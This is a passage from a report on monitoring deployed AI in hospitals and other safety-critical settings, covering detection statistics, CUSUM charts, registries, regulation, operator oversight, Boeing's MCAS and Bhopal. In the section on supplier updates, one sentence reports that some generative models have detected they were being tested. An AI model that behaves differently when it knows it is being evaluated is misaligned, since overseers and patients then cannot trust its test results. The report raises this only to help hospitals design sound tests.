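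The study's record of which patients had sepsis was also incomplete. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis therefore counted as not having it, and the model was scored as correct if it gave no alert. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that alerts can also prompt treatment that changes the outcomes used to score the model.

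The results appeared more than three years after Epic released the second version, by which time 731 hospitals were using it. They also cover only the period just after each health system switched, so a hospital that wants to know whether the model got worse later has to keep counting its own cases.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the X-ray tool's miss rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With *p*₀ as the old rate and *p*₁ as the new one, the number of confirmed cancers it needs is approximately:

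*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The top of the fraction is 0.358 + 0.222 = 0.580. Dividing by 0.025 gives 23.2, and squaring that gives about 540 cancers. Since 2% of patients have cancer, the hospital must examine about 27,000 people. It would expect 27 misses at the old rate and about 40 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at roughly 36.

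A hospital that examines 10,000 patients a year would need 2.7 years to collect these cases. In that time, the tool would miss about 14 more cancers than at the old rate, and if clinicians still caught 80% of its misses, about three more patients would go home undiagnosed. Frequent reviews don't solve the problem. The hospital's monthly check uses the latest 300 confirmed cancers, which go back 18 months. In a sample plan from *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, staff review a model's performance by subgroup every quarter. At this hospital, a quarter's data would include only 50 cancers across all subgroups.

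The calculation also assumes the hospital knows the old rate exactly. If the hospital has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample of the same size, it needs about 1,160 cancers in each sample. For a group of patients with a tenth of the cancers, the same test takes ten times as long.

Large failures are much easier to detect. If the miss rate jumped to 15%, the formula would give about 45 cancers, which this hospital would see in less than three months. A small hospital can therefore detect a breakdown in its tool fairly quickly, but not a moderate decline.

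### Checking after every case

A hospital can look at the results before all 540 cases are in. But if it repeated the same test every month, each test would add another chance of a false alarm, and the total risk would soon be far above 5%. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated checking. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes this general kind of surveillance, after every new case or at set intervals, and notes that researchers on prediction models had yet to adopt it from other fields.

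For the X-ray tool, the chart works like this:

1. The hospital starts with a score of zero.
2. For each confirmed cancer, it adds 15 points if the tool missed it and subtracts 1 point if the tool caught it.
3. If the score would fall below zero, the hospital sets it to zero.
4. If the score reaches a chosen alarm level, such as 100, somebody investigates.

The points come from comparing the two miss rates. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at a 7.5% miss rate as at 5%, while a catch is slightly less likely (92.5% against 95%). The logarithms of these two ratios are 0.405 and −0.027, so a miss counts about 15 times as much as a catch. At a 5% miss rate, the tool misses one in every 20 cancers on average. The hospital adds 15 points for the miss and subtracts one for each of the 19 catches, so the score tends to fall back towards zero. At 7.5%, there are only about 12 catches for each miss, so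 the score tends to rise.

Without the reset at zero, a long run of good results would build up a large negative score, which would delay the alarm when performance later declined.

Choosing the alarm level involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. The table gives the averages for this chart, assuming that misses occur independently.

| Alarm level | Cancers between false alarms at a 5% miss rate | Cancers until an alarm at a 7.5% miss rate |
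|---|---|---|
| 60 | 630 | 170 |
| 80 | 1,400 | 250 |
| 100 | 2,800 | 340 |
| 120 | 5,500 | 440 |

With 200 cancers a year, an alarm level of 60 would detect the rise after about 10 months on average and raise a false alarm about every three years. A level of 100 would take about 20 months, with a false alarm every 14 years. The lower level looks better here, since finding the problem 10 months sooner is worth an investigation every three years. A registry that ran hundreds of these charts would need a higher level, or it would have several false alarms a week. If the miss rate jumped to 15%, even the level of 100 would raise an alarm after about 70 cancers.

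Late diagnoses can distort the chart. A patient whom the tool flags may have a biopsy within weeks, while a missed cancer may take a year to come to light. If the hospital adds cases as soon as doctors confirm them, the newest cases will be mostly cancers the tool caught, and the score will stay low even after the tool has got worse. The hospital should wait until every patient from a given month has had the same follow-up time, perhaps a year, before entering that month's cases together. This reduces the distortion but adds a year to the delay, so the hospital also needs faster checks.

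### Pooling results across hospitals

Fifty hospitals of this size would together see 540 cancers in about 20 days. A pooled registry is therefore a good way to detect a change that affects every hospital, such as a faulty software update, but it can obscure a problem at one of them. If the tool missed 15% of cancers at one hospital and 5% at the other 49, the pooled miss rate would be 5.2%. A registry has to compare each hospital with the rest as well as track the pooled rate.

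The American College of Radiology (2024) launched Assess-AI, a registry that collects the results of imaging AI along with patients' demographics, details of the scan and information from the radiologist's report. According to Axis Imaging News' *ACR Launches AI Quality Registry*, hospitals can see how well the AI agrees with their radiologists' reports and how they compare with national figures. In 2026 the college approved its first practice guidance for imaging AI, which covers monitoring, and published the registry's technical design (DI Europe, *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, 2026).

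Assess-AI can show that agreement between the AI and radiologists has dropped at one hospital while holding steady elsewhere, which gives the hospital a reason to look at its scanners, patients and radiologists. But pooling data doesn't remove the weakness of agreement with a report described earlier. A million reports would measure very precisely how often the AI and radiologists agree, but wouldn't show how often both are wrong. The registry would be more useful for safety cases if hospitals linked a sample of its records to biopsies and later diagnoses.

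Registries also have practical limits. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of research on medical devices, lists incomplete coverage, uneven data quality and high running costs. It rates incident reports as weaker evidence, because people underreport problems and nobody knows how many patients the devices were used on.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has been slower to act. A study cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* found that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI came with a plan for monitoring after deployment. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that developers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital.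 It asked what people measure in practice, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. The request, which closed for comments on 1 December 2025, proposed no new policy.

The FDA took several steps on AI in 2026, but none yet tells hospitals what they must measure. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including their monitoring after sale. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments on it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October the agency put AI among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. On 3 December ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that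 ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from a group of hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so results will take some time.

### When the supplier changes the model

All of these counts are comparable only if the hospital is measuring the same model throughout. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can replace it overnight, and the hospital's past results then describe a model it no longer uses.

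The simplest protection is to record the model's version with every result and to treat a new version as a trigger. A product name isn't enough, because it can cover several different models. Wong and colleagues report that 95 organisations were using the second version of Epic's model in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first. All four health systems in their study had also tuned the second version on their own patients' data, so they were running four different models under one name. The hospital should ask for a version number that changes whenever anything that affects the output does, including filters and any standing instructions that the supplier gives the model. The hospital would still be relying on the supplier to update that number correctly.

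A fixed reference test, like the one suggested earlier for an AI agent's tools, doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. Suppose the hospital regularly reruns the same 200 X-rays that show cancer, and the tool missed 10 of them last week. This week it misses the same 10 and 5 more. If the tool normally gives the same answer to the same image, the hospital can tell without a statistical test that something in the software has changed. The new misses are also decent evidence that the change was for the worse, because if each changed answer were equally likely to be an improvement or a new mistake, all five would be mistakes only once in 32 times. With new patients, the hospital would have needed about 540 cancers to detect the same rise in the miss rate.

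Rao and colleagues point out that generative models can give different answers to the same question, so the hospital should run each case several times at the start to learn how much the answers normally vary. They also note that some models have detected that they were being tested. Such models may behave differently in ordinary use, so reference cases should look like everyday requests and reach the model by the same route. The hospital should also keep the cases private, or the supplier might train the next version on them.

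How often to run the test depends on who controls the updates. The Paragon Health Institute proposes that hospitals retest devices at intervals that lengthen as a device proves stable. Its scheme also keeps patients' data private from the manufacturer and the manufacturer's code private from the hospital. Longer intervals make sense for software that can't change without the hospital's consent, but much less for a model on the supplier's servers, because a year of stable results is weak evidence of how the next update will perform. Running 200 stored images takes few resources, so the hospital might as well do it every day.

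A fixed test can't detect a change in the patients, because its cases stay the same. If an update changes the test's results, the hospital can also run the old and new versions side by side on current patients. The four health systems in the sepsis study calculated the first version's scores in the background while doctors received alerts from the second. A customer can compare versions this way only if the supplier keeps the old one available, so the contract should require it.

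There is little evidence about how well such checks work in practice. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor and audit AI in operation. Many proposed a design or a prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic conditions or over a long period.

### Outputs with no single right answer

A hospital that uses a language model to draft discharge letters can define what counts as a serious mistake, such as a missing drug, a wrong dose or an invented diagnosis, and have doctors check a random sample of letters against the patients' records. It can't grade a letter by comparing it with a reference letter, because two good letters about the same patient can differ in almost every sentence.

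Two doctors should independently mark some of the same letters. If they often disagree about which errors are serious, the hospital has to tighten its definitions before it can rely on the error rate. The hospital should also mix in some letters from before a model update, without telling the doctors which they are, so that it can distinguish a change in the letters from a change in how strictly the doctors mark.

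Confirming that serious mistakes are rare takes a lot of doctors' time. If they read 300 random letters and find no serious mistakes, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of letters contain one. At five minutes a letter, that takes 25 hours. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would have to read 3,000 letters without finding a serious mistake, which would take 250 hours.

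Other language models can do some of the reading. The FDA is paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to test this on radiology reports, according to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026). Several different models will grade human-written and AI-written reports from about a million examinations. Radiologists will review the cases with the largest discrepancies to determine whether the report or the panel of models was at fault. The project began in June 2026 and runs for 18 months. Its scale would make it possible to study rare diseases and particular makes of scanner, which studies with human readers often can't do because they cover only a few hundred cases.

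The models may all make the same mistakes, and nobody would then review the reports they wrongly accept. Experts therefore need to read a random sample of the accepted reports too. Suppose a hospital's grading software checks 10,000 discharge letters and flags 300, and doctors confirm serious mistakes in 120 of them. That suggests an error rate of 1.2%. The doctors then read 500 random letters from the 9,700 that the software passed and find serious mistakes in 5. At that rate, about 97 of the passed letters contain serious mistakes, so the estimated error rate rises to about 2.2%. The software would then have missed nearly half of the letters with serious mistakes, which the hospital could not have learned from the flagged letters alone. These estimates are uncertain, because finding 5 in 500 is consistent with anything from about 30 to 230 such letters among the 9,700.

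## Monitoring how operators use the system

The hospital's safety case for its X-ray tool relies on clinicians to catch most of the cancers that the tool misses. Clinicians are harder to monitor than the tool, because their habits can change without the announcement that comes with a new version of the tool.

Many safety cases count a person as a safeguard, for example by stating that "the clinician makes the final decision." People catch errors only under certain conditions, and the safeguard can fail if any one of them is missing, even though the statement seems to cover almost any error the software could make.

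| What the operator needs | How it could fail with the X-ray tool | What the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A clinician glances at the image and accepts the result | Share of deliberately planted errors that clinicians catch |
| Time | Forty X-rays arrive in the last hour of a shift | X-rays per clinician per hour |
| Competence | A new doctor has only ever read X-rays with the tool's help | Accuracy on a test set without the tool |
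| Authority to disagree | Overruling the tool requires a written explanation, while agreeing takes one click | Extra steps for an override, and what happened to staff who made one |
| Good enough information | The screen shows a compressed image in which small tumours are invisible | Whether experts can find the errors on the same screen |

The last check should come before the others, because if experts with plenty of time can't find the tool's errors on that screen, more attentive clinicians won't either. The other conditions matter just as much. The Uber operator in Tempe, for example, had the authority to brake but was looking at a phone.

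### Procedures and everyday practice

Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which procedures describe, from work as done. Suppose the hospital's procedure tells clinicians to read each X-ray, record a finding and only then open the tool's result. On busy evenings they open the result first to see which patients are urgent. This is sensible, since patients who probably have cancer get attention sooner. But the safety case assumed that clinicians would form their own view, and on those evenings they read the X-rays already knowing the tool's answer.

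A manager who checked the records would find a clinician's reading for every X-ray and conclude that staff were following the procedure. Telling staff to follow it more strictly would delay urgent patients. Once the hospital knows why staff open the result early, it could have the software sort the list by urgency without showing individual results, though the order would still reveal something about them.

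Some practices leave no trace in the deployer's systems. For example, Rao and colleagues report that employees with an authorised AI tool may still use other AI services on their personal accounts.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. Operators agree with it in 970 cases and overrule it in 30. A manager could take 97% agreement as a sign of a good tool or of inattentive staff. Operators may have caught between 0 and 30 of the 50 errors.

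| Errors caught | Correct answers overruled | Share of errors caught | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| 15 | 15 | 30% | 50 |
| 0 | 30 | 0% | 80 |

In the middle row, the operators leave as many wrong answers as the tool would by itself, and in the bottom row they leave more.

The agreement rate can still disprove a claim. Operators can't correct more errors than they overrule cases, so 30 overrides mean that they caught at most 60% of the 50 errors. Catching 75% would take at least 38 overrides, so if the safety case required that, the deployer would know the claim was false without reviewing any cases. But 38 or more overrides wouldn't show that the claim was true.

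The deployer needs to know the catch rate, which is the share of the tool's errors that operators correct. It also needs to know the share of correct answers that operators overrule, because an operator who overruled every answer would have a catch rate of 100%.

To estimate the catch rate, experts can review all 30 overrides and a random sample of the 970 agreements. They shouldn't know what the tool or the operator answered, because that could influence them too. Suppose 20 of the overrides corrected an error, and the experts find 6 errors in a sample of 194 agreements. The sample is a fifth of all the agreements, which suggests about 30 errors among the 970. The operators therefore caught 20 of an estimated 50 errors, a catch rate of about 40%.

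This estimate is rough. Finding 6 errors in the sample is consistent with about 13 to 62 errors among all the agreements, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 24% to 61%. At five minutes each, the 224 reviews would also take nearly 19 hours.

### Planting errors

Airports face a harder version of this problem, because real bombs almost never appear in luggage. They use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software reveals that it was a test if the screener reports the weapon, and records a miss otherwise. Because the airport knows which images contain an inserted weapon, it can measure how well its screeners work without waiting for a real attack.

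The hospital could do the same by adding old X-rays of confirmed cancers to the list under invented names, with the tool's result set to "clear". The tool misses only about 10 cancers a year at this hospital, whereas two planted cases a week would give about 100 errors a year and add 1% to the workload.

If clinicians caught 70 of the 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 60% and 79%, so a year of testing might not show whether they met the 75% limit. Testing would reveal a serious decline much sooner. If the rate had fallen to 30%, clinicians would probably catch no more than nine of the first 20 errors. With a true rate of 75%, they would catch that few less than 1% of the time.

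Planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, or the estimate will be wrong. Cancers that the tool has missed are the best source, but the hospital has to keep replacing them because clinicians will start to recognise them. Clinicians who expect tests may also look harder at everything, which is good for patients but means the measured rate applies only to places where the testing continues.

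The hospital must also remove each planted case before anyone acts on it, so that no invented patient takes up a real appointment. Some errors would be too dangerous to plant during real use, such as a wrong dose recommendation for a real patient or a malfunction in an aircraft's controls with passengers on board. These tests belong in a simulator, and their results depend on how faithfully it reproduces the failure.

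### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. It activated if even one of the two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the movement and correct it immediately, so it classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

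Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Engineers moved the simulated tail surface as MCAS would, and pilots felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. On the real flights, the same fault also made the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings.

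Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The NTSB found that the crews on both flights, and on an earlier flight with the same fault, responded differently from one another and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. It cited research showing that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response. Boeing had tested whether pilots could handle uncommanded stabilizer movement without the accompanying alerts, which was an easier task than the one the crews faced.

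Boeing also had a warning from its own tests. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, whereas federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Although one slow response doesn't show how most pilots would perform, it was evidence against an assumption about all trained pilots and should have prompted more tests.

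On the flight before the first crash, a good outcome hid a weak safeguard. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off power to the tail control. They landed safely. The captain reported the alerts but not the use of the switches, so the next day's crew didn't learn what had worked. A count of safe landings would have included this flight as a success for the two-pilot crew, although they had needed help from someone who happened to be on board.

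After the crashes, the NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, develop methods for validating such assumptions. The NTSB also wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found existing ways of assessing human error unsatisfactory.

### Observation, cameras, logs and interviews

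Airlines also study pilots on ordinary flights. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer, often another pilot, sits in the cockpit and notes the difficulties the crew meets, the errors it makes and how it handles them. Observers don't record names, and crews can refuse to take part. An observer can notice what instruments don't record, such as a captain dismissing a junior colleague's doubts. But each observation takes a whole flight, so airlines can cover only a small sample. Crews are probably also more careful when observed.

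Cars that need a supervising driver can continuously monitor the driver's attention with a camera that tracks their eyes and head. The car can sound a warning or slow down if the driver looks away for too long. Some systems instead check for hands on the steering wheel, but a driver can keep their hands there while reading a phone. Cameras are better, but they may miss a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else. Cameras also raise privacy concerns because they record people's faces for hours.

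Software logs are the cheapest method and cover every case. For the X-ray tool, they could record how long each image stayed open, whether the clinician recorded a reading before opening the tool's result, and how often clinicians overruled the tool. Approving an X-ray after one second shows that the clinician didn't examine it properly, but leaving it open for three minutes doesn't show that they did, since they may have been on the phone. The hospital should therefore track the share of very short readings instead of the average time. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues thought organisations should study such usage data more closely.

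Interviews can explain the patterns in the logs. Asking staff "When did you last overrule the tool, and what happened next?" will probably produce a more useful answer than asking "Do you check every result?", because they know how they are supposed to answer the second question. Interviews take time, but automated surveys are a poor replacement. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up questions or answer them only when unhappy.

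The methods work best together. In the earlier example, the logs would show that clinicians open the tool's result first in the evenings, and an interview would reveal that they do so to find urgent patients. Planted errors in the evening and morning lists would then show whether the habit makes clinicians miss more of the tool's mistakes.

### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's answer even when it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered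 advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

The trial compared doctors who got bad advice with doctors who got good advice, and had no group working without advice. It therefore can't show how doctors would have done alone, and some of the gap may reflect help that the group with bad advice missed. Written cases also lack the colleagues and follow-up tests that might catch a mistake in a hospital. The result is still a good reason not to treat training as proof that doctors will notice errors.

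Alarm fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people who receive many false alarms start to ignore correct ones. In the Michigan evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model, a nurse who dismissed every alert would usually have been right. How a system presents its warnings also matters. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) notes that some doctors found the sound of a detection system especially disturbing but didn't mind the boxes it drew on the screen.

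A hospital has to monitor both over-reliance on the tool and alarm fatigue, because a remedy for one can worsen the other. If it urges clinicians to challenge the tool more often, they may catch more of its errors but also dismiss more of its correct warnings. To detect alarm fatigue, the hospital can measure the share of correct alerts that staff act on in time. A falling response rate across all alerts is weaker evidence, because staff may have become better at recognising the false ones.

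### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Some safety cases also depend on how well people work without the system. If an image comes from an untested X-ray machine, the hospital plans to have a clinician read it unaided, which protects patients only if clinicians can still read images well on their own.

The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

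*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. It compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

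The study doesn't establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but these patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the study lacked data on withdrawal times, or how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they removed the camera. Shorter inspections could explain a lower detection rate.

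The detection rate with AI switched on is another reason for caution. In the second period it was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the endoscopists had become worse only when working alone, the rate with AI should have stayed at least as high as before. Either a change in the patients or a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for would explain a fall in both groups.

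Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

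The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. This difference matters because, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. Their trial also can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

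A Japanese study found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, but it started a dispute about what to measure. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI and only 0.7% with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation.

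Henry and East identify a real problem for monitoring, whoever is right about the cancers. The detection rate has been useful mainly because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. If software points out the smallest adenomas, a doctor could achieve a high rate without inspecting carefully.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that doctors who use AI may redirect their attention to other tasks. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as a source of hypotheses, not definitive conclusions. A hospital doesn't need to wait for that debate to end, since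 checking unaided performance would reveal a decline whatever its cause.

### Objections to monitoring staff

Monitoring can damage the trust that honest reporting depends on. Staff who think managers will use a log against them may stop reporting near misses. Staff may also change their behaviour to suit the measure. If the hospital treats frequent overrides as a sign of attention, clinicians can overrule the tool in harmless cases to look careful. Planted errors also deceive people about their own work, even if everyone knows the programme exists.

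These are good reasons to restrict how the deployer uses the data. The deployer can agree on the rules with staff before monitoring starts, tell them that some cases are planted without saying which, and keep the results out of pay and disciplinary decisions. It should define any exceptions, such as deliberate harm, in advance. The cockpit audits, for example, record no names. In the Norwegian trial, the endoscopists consented to the use of their data, and the national registry identified them by number.

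Individual results are also often too uncertain to justify punishment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 825 colonoscopies before the change and another 825 after it. The busiest endoscopist in the Norwegian trial did 325 in the first phase. A ranking of doctors based on a few months of data would largely reflect luck and differences between their patients.

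But if results are completely anonymous, nobody can help the doctor who misses the most, and that doctor's patients remain at risk. Zhou's hospital reports each endoscopist's detection rate and withdrawal times, and helps those with low rates to improve. A reasonable compromise is to give each doctor's results to that doctor and a senior colleague who acts as a coach, while managers see only team totals. The coach would involve managers only if serious problems continued after support.

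The deployer can also check whether monitoring has made staff less open by comparing the number of near-miss reports before and after it began. A drop could mean that the work has become safer, but if the catch rate on planted errors hasn't improved, staff may be reporting a smaller share of near misses.

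## Monitoring governance

Like every other check, a near-miss report protects patients only if someone with the power to act reads it and the hospital then fixes the problem. A hospital could measure its X-ray tool's miss rate accurately and still keep using the tool for months after the rate crossed the limit.

Most safety cases rely on at least five governance conditions, whether or not they state them. The table gives an indicator for each, using the X-ray tool as the example. The triggers are illustrative.

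| Condition | How it can fail unnoticed | Indicator | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each check and safeguard has a named owner | The owner left in May and nobody took over | Changes to the tool or its limits that no owner reviewed | One |
| Somebody on duty can stop the tool | Night staff need permission from a manager who isn't on call | Time that staff take to switch the tool off in a drill | 15 minutes |
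| Monitoring has enough people and time | The analyst who runs the monthly check is also covering two vacancies | Scheduled checks that staff missed or did late | Two in a quarter |
| Reports reach people who can act | The committee's summary leaves out failed checks | Time from alarm to decision | Two days |
| Staff complete corrections | A manager closes an action when the new part is ordered, not when it works | Overdue actions that affect a claim in the safety case | One |

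### Getting the measurements right

The time from alarm to decision is more useful when the hospital splits it into steps. Suppose the tool's miss rate crosses its limit on 3 March. The clinical safety lead opens the report on 10 March, a committee decides on 28 March to add a second reader, and that reader starts on 4 April. The response takes 32 days, although the safety case allows only two, and the tool processes about 880 X-rays in that time. The longest delay is the 18-day wait for the committee, so the hospital could let the safety lead add a second reader without the committee's approval.

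Real alarms may be too rare for the hospital to measure its usual response time. It can instead hold drills, in which it sends a test report of a failed check and times the response.

The average time taken to close corrective actions can hide overdue ones, because it leaves out actions that are still open. If staff have closed 36 of 40 actions in an average of 12 days and the other four have been open for 200 days, the average is still 12 days. The hospital should therefore report how many actions are overdue, how old the oldest is and which claim each one affects. Linking actions to claims also addresses Leveson's criticism of backlogs as a general measure, because it separates a faulty patient-record link from peeling paint.

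Unreviewed changes are harder to count because they don't appear in the register of reviews. To find them, the hospital has to compare that register with a separate record, such as the tool's log of its settings. Any change in the log without a matching review counts as unreviewed, unless it falls within limits the hospital approved in advance.

### Bhopal

In December 1984, the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, and thousands of people died. Leveson attributes the accident to a long decline, in which almost every cause of the release was present before the event that triggered it.

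The plant was losing money, and Union Carbide ordered cost cuts without considering how they might affect safety. Staff ignored the operating manual's rule never to fill the tanks more than half full. They also switched off the chemical's refrigeration unit, most likely to save money, and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match. Gauges were often inaccurate or broken. Managers cut maintenance severely and left critical jobs unfilled when someone called in sick.

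Two years earlier, an audit had found that many safety devices were inadequate or didn't work. These included alarms, the flare tower (which burns off escaping gas) and the scrubber (which neutralises it). The audit had also recorded most of the practices that led directly to the accident, such as cleaning filters without first inserting slip blinds, which are plates that seal off a pipe. Union Carbide didn't follow up to make sure the plant corrected them. A similar accident the year before the disaster killed one person, and the plant carried on as before.

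| What happened | Indicator | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| The plant left audit findings uncorrected | Age of the oldest overdue safety finding | About two years |
| Staff raised the alarm threshold | Changes to safety limits without independent review | At least one, unless a reviewer had agreed to it |
| Staff switched off the refrigeration | Days that a required safeguard has been out of service | A total that rose every day |
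| Critical jobs stayed empty | Shifts with a critical job unfilled | A rise whenever somebody was off sick |
| A fatal accident led to no correction | Serious incidents without a completed correction | One |

The second row matters most for monitoring because staff disabled the technical warning when they raised the alarm threshold. A count of unreviewed changes would still have increased at that point.

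Anyone who chooses indicators after a disaster can make them fit, so this table is weak evidence that indicators would have prevented this disaster. Union Carbide already had much of the information in the audit report, but it lacked a process that forced somebody to act on it. A monthly count of overdue findings would probably have changed little if it had gone only to managers under orders to cut costs. The count needed to reach somebody who could stop production and didn't have to answer for the plant's losses.

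### Legal duties to monitor

The EU's AI Act divides the monitoring of "high-risk" AI between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. High-risk systems include AI for certain listed uses and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 72, as reproduced in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. The effort should be proportionate to the risks.

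The deployer's duties appear in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The deployer must do the following:

- Give the job of overseeing the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Monitor the system on the basis of the developer's instructions.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them.
- Suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, and inform the authorities and the developer or distributor.
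- Report a serious incident immediately, to the developer first.

These duties match several of the governance conditions above, particularly the authority to stop. They include no numerical limits, so a deployer has to decide what miss rate justifies suspension.

Neither article has much practical force yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules, including Article 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it concerns only high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so Article 72 probably has no effect until they apply.

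One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The European Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for developers' monitoring plans.

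Systems already in use when the rules start to apply may be exempt for longer, because the rules cover them only after a significant change to their design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that bought an X-ray tool in 2027, for example, could use it for years without any duty under Article 26. The tool's developer would still have to monitor it under the EU's law on medical devices.

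Road vehicles mostly come under other rules. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that can keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents that these systems cause and to report critical ones to the authority that approved the car.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform against a published statement of safety principles, so the companies aren't the only ones reviewing the data. Withholding safety information can be a crime. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

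### What the developer and deployer can't see

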